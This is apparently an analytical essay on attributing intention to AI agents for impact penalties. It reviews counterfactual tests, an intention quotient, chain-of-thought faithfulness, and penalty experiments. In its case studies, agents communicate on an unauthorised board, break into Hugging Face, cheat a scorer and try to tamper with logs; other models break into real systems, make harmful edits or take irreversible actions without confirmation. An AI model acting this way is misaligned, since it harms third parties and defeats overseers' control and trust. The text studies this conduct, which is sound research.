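Researchers can try to reconstruct an agent's beliefs and preferences. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity before it began reasoning could always detect whether it held the key, even in situations they had not been trained on. Its preferences were harder to recover. Okcu and colleagues fitted a value to each state from the model's choices after reasoning, and these values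 predicted 45.2% of its choices in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The maze had only 39 open squares, so a utility function for an agent on a building site is likely to be much harder to recover.

### Fixing an outcome and watching the agent

Ward and colleagues proposed a second definition that can be tested without looking inside the agent or knowing its utility function. The tester guarantees that some outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have the same effect, the agent intended that outcome.

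Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their original definition under two assumptions. First, whatever the tester changes, the agent switches to the policy with the highest expected utility. Second, if its old policy and the alternative are equally good, the agent switches. Real agents meet these assumptions only roughly, and the test is very permissive. A thermostat stops heating a room that something else is keeping warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a utility maximiser.

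Their first case is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns reward for collecting a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not enough of a reason for its behaviour, although its designers had rewarded nothing else. A second agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. When the coin was directly in front of this agent, it no longer went to the end, so by the test it did intend to get the coin.

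This matters for an impact penalty because both agents would have looked the same on the original levels. A designer who inferred the agent's intention from the reward would have been wrong about the first agent, and could not have discovered the mistake by watching it on those levels. Ward and colleagues also note that their own check is incomplete, because in theory the tester should try every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible.

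Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model in 2023, by changing its prompts. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

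In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on, so the test detected an intended means as well as an intended end.

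The test went wrong in the last case, where a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives, because it stopped helping once that outcome was certain.

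Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until the user named it, like the nephew who ran over a pedestrian without knowing it was his uncle. In that case, it did not intend the user to learn anything dangerous, and the test went wrong because the testers were mistaken about its beliefs. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the name of the explosive shifted it from being helpful to being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

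The first reading seems more plausible, but one exchange can't settle it. As a control, the tester could name the explosive without claiming that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name rather than the guaranteed outcome would explain its change in behavior.

The difficulty is likely to recur with language models. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), attributing beliefs to them can be much harder than to people or animals, because their beliefs change easily with context and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The researchers actually moved the coin in CoinRun, but in the heart attack case they only added a sentence, which GPT-4 could have taken as a fact, part of a story or a hint about the answer the user wanted.

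### Scoring a policy

*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis from 2025, replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. For a given outcome, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, a program calculates three probabilities: the highest that any acceptable way of driving could produce (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the agent's own policy produces (P_agent). The intention quotient is then

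ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The denominator is the agent's agency, meaning how much its choices can affect the outcome. Suppose the worst driving would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.8, the most careful with probability 0.2, and the agent with probability 0.65. The quotient is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, which is fairly strong evidence of intent. On sheet ice, these probabilities might be 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94. The quotient is 0.8, but this is very weak evidence because agency is only 0.05.

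The thesis applies this to a simulated fatal collision on a wet road, where a parked truck hid the pedestrian from the car. The analysis counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, and it required an agency of at least 0.5. As the car approached the pedestrian, its quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18. The program therefore generated similar scenarios in which the road was drier, the pedestrian bolder or the truck absent, and averaged over them, giving more weight to moments of high agency.

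| Hand-built driver | Scenarios needed | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian when it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

The scores match how the drivers were built. A driver built to hit someone waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable. A reckless one drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is, so it gets the middle score, between those of the best and worst policies.

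But the quotient measures how reliably a policy produces an outcome, not whether the agent aims at it. For example, Bob burned down his garage for the insurance, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's car. If the fire was certain to destroy the car and Bob could have avoided this, P_agent and P_max are 1, P_min is 0, and the quotient is 1. The quotient for the insurance payment is also 1. The measure therefore gives the same score to a goal and a near-certain side effect, although intention was added to the impact penalty to distinguish them.

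Varying the scenario could separate them. If the car had been parked down the road, Bob would still have burned the garage, and the car would have survived. But the thesis's method would miss this because it keeps only the variations in which the harm still occurs.

The quotient also does not account for the agent's beliefs, as the thesis acknowledges. It describes a car whose camera misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80, so the car speeds only in slow areas. The method would classify this speeding as intentional. The thesis defends this result by arguing that, for other road users, a systematic fault is as bad as a bad intention. That is reasonable for deciding whether to take the car off the road, but an engineer repairing it would need to know whether the fault is in the camera or the goal.

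Size is another obstacle, because the method needs a complete probabilistic model of the environment and the agent's choice in every relevant state. The driving model had about 120,000 states, and a program could check it in under a second. For an agent built from a neural network, someone would first have to record its choice in each state in a table, at least for the part of the environment that matters.

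### Measuring how intentional a system is

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no model of the environment. Its Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features of its behaviour: whether it has a stable purpose, foresees consequences, acts without being prompted, sticks to plans over time, and chooses suitable means for its goals. The average score determines the system's level, also from 0 to 4, and higher levels require closer supervision. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little oversight scores about 3.0, or level 3, so a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

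They state that the test concerns behaviour, not consciousness, and that nobody has validated it yet. Averaging the scores may be a problem, because a system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2 and is rated level 3. In criminal law, however, a person who foresees nothing can hardly have intended or known about the result.

The test also estimates only how far a system behaves like something with intentions. It doesn't identify which consequences the system intends, and an impact penalty has to separate those from side effects. Two building agents could both score 3.2 while one buys timber and the other strips it from the neighbour's house. The score may still help a designer decide how much supervision an agent needs. Chiappetta and Mahari point out that the score depends on design choices, so a developer can lower it by limiting an agent's memory, how far it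 plans ahead or what it may start on its own.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a more direct way to test their intentions. In the banana test, GPT-4 wrote that it needed to make the user say "monkey" first, and then did so. If the written reasons are the real ones, a court or a designer could read them to learn what the model intended.

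Okcu and colleagues tested how closely gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning tracks its choice of move by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing the model to pick a direction. The move it finally made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions the model explicitly committed to a move in writing, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

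So the model has usually decided before it writes the sentence announcing its decision. The reasoning it writes before that sentence still seems to influence its choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed the transplanted text. But written reasoning seems to be unreliable evidence of when the model decided, and perhaps of why.

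A few of the model's mistakes are harder for any definition of intention to handle. In three cases it walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The model probably had the information and didn't use it when choosing, though the same behavior in a person would suggest that they wanted to hit the wall. The causal definitions assume that an agent picks the best action given its beliefs, and when that assumption fails, they can classify a mistake as intended.

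### Two sets of break-ins

In 2026 these questions arose in cases of real damage. Criminal law has useful grades of fault for such cases. From most to least serious, they are purpose, knowledge, recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk), and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed).

The first case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning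 how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a post with the same title that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

If the inferred motive is right, the agents broke in purposely, as a means to an end. Their conduct also fits Bratman's marks of intention, since they worked on the same problem for days and adjusted their methods. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they aimed to damage Hugging Face. That harm looks like a side effect, and the question is whether the agents knew about it.

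Some of the best evidence on this comes from an agent that refused to take part. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes its reasoning. The agent had worked out that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to run code on Hugging Face, and it called this malicious. This shows that an agent in that evaluation could recognise the wrong, which is roughly what negligence requires, but it doesn't prove that the others did recognise it. If they did and carried on, they were at least reckless.

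A developer could test the motive by giving new agents the scoring rules at the start and seeing whether they still tried to break in. If they didn't, learning the rules was probably the motive, and publishing them would be an easy remedy. If they did, the developer would have to look for another motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover similar questions, including how an agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. California's suit over the attack concerns what the company could foresee, so the court may never need to decide what the agents intended.

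The second case involves Anthropic's Claude models, which broke into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

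The models seem to have been reckless if they registered that evidence and explained it away, but the finding supports only negligence if they never registered it. Either way, they intended to break into what they took to be a simulated target. Someone who shoots at what he believes is a dummy intends to hit it and doesn't intend to kill anyone, though he may be very much at fault for not checking.

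An impact penalty based on the agent's own forecasts would have had little effect here. Suppose an agent assigns a 95% probability to being in a simulation, where nothing it breaks matters. It would count real damage of size 5 as only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points. The penalty works only if someone else supplies the probability or the agent has to treat its surroundings as real.

### Reducing side effects without settling intention

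Developers can also try to reduce the damage without deciding what the agent intended. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested this with pairs of language-model agents that worked on shared code. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often edited their own files at each other's request, and some of these edits broke services belonging to teams that were not present.

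The experimenters defined harm in advance, using a but-for test. Every absent team had automatic tests of whether its services still worked, and a favour counted as harmful if those tests failed and undoing the favour made them pass. The experimenters had also checked that each risky request had a safe alternative, such as adding a separate setting for one service instead of changing the setting that all the services shared. The agents could not see the absent teams' tests, and the tests they could see still passed after a harmful edit, so without further information, their harmful favours were negligent at worst.

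In the penalty condition, the instructions told the agents that they would lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, the same amount as they earned for passing a test of their own. Nobody retrained them. The penalty cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer of them. Two other groups received no penalty but saw reports of the tests that had failed after the previous task. One kind of report named the files responsible, and the other also identified the exact change. Each condition had 200 risky tasks, which gives these counts:

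| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Reports naming the files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Reports naming the exact change | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty looks better in counts than in percentages. It halved the number of harmful favours, while harmless ones increased by 20 because agents often found a safer way to help. In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a limit for every service from 100 to 1,000. With the penalty, it created a separate limit for the service that needed one. The penalty also caused some excess caution. In another task, an agent made a safe change without the penalty, but with it the agent only endorsed the proposal and left the edit to the absent reviewer.

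The most detailed reports prevented harm about as well as the penalty did and preserved far more help. The comparison is confounded, though, because agents under the penalty also saw a running record of the points they had lost, which is a form of feedback. All four conditions used a single model, GPT-6-Luna, and the choice of model may matter more than any of these measures. In the study's main experiment, which had no penalty, between 25% and 75% of risky favours caused harm with three of the models, compared with at most 1.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

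These results support penalising harm that somebody has already defined, but not a value-free penalty, because a change that broke no test incurred no penalty, however large it was. In the house example, it is as if the neighbour had left a sensor to check whether his walls were standing, and the family's new home had not triggered it.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* defines harm for each tool rather than for each task. Each tool has a label stating whether it only computes, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, even one the user asked for. A program can check whether the agent followed this rule from the record of its actions, without knowing what the agent intended.

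Before Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on correct examples of an office assistant's work, it made 94 deletions and other irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training, it made none. The model was also tested on 547 tasks in an online shop, using tools that weren't in the training examples. There, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 7 times. After training on one version of the office data it did so 24 times, and after training on another, 37 times.

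The trained model seems to have tied its habit of asking to particular tool names, much as the first CoinRun agent tied its behaviour to the end of the level. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tool names during training reduced the figure only to 19. Another version of the training, which contrasted good actions with bad ones, cut unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, but the resulting model completed 16.6 percentage points fewer tasks than one given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. An agent's record on familiar tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do with new tools, whether the designer is looking for an intention or only for a safe habit.

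### Objective standards

Chiappetta and Mahari describe how legal rules that depend on intent may leave nobody liable if no intention can be established. The developer may not have had the required state of mind, the user may have been too far removed from the decision, and the AI system can't bear legal duties.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for a state of mind in AI programs. It should instead apply objective standards to them and hold the people and companies behind them responsible for the result. A court would ask whether the conduct was reasonable given its risks, as it does in negligence cases. Because the court would judge what the agent did without having to determine why, this approach avoids the problems of the translation case and the misread speed limits.

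However, the standard ignores the difference between deliberate and accidental harm, which sometimes matters. If one agent strips the neighbour's wall for timber and another knocks it down after misreading a plan, both have acted unreasonably and their owners owe the same repair. But the first owner needs to change what the agent is trying to do, while the second needs to give the agent a better plan. A company might also have less reason to find out whether its agent pursued a harm for days or caused it by mistake if the damages are the same.

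An impact penalty based on an objective standard would give the right results in the house example, because a reasonable builder hands over the key and leaves the neighbour's walls alone. But to apply the standard to an unfamiliar task, the agent would need to know which risks people consider worth taking and for whose benefit.
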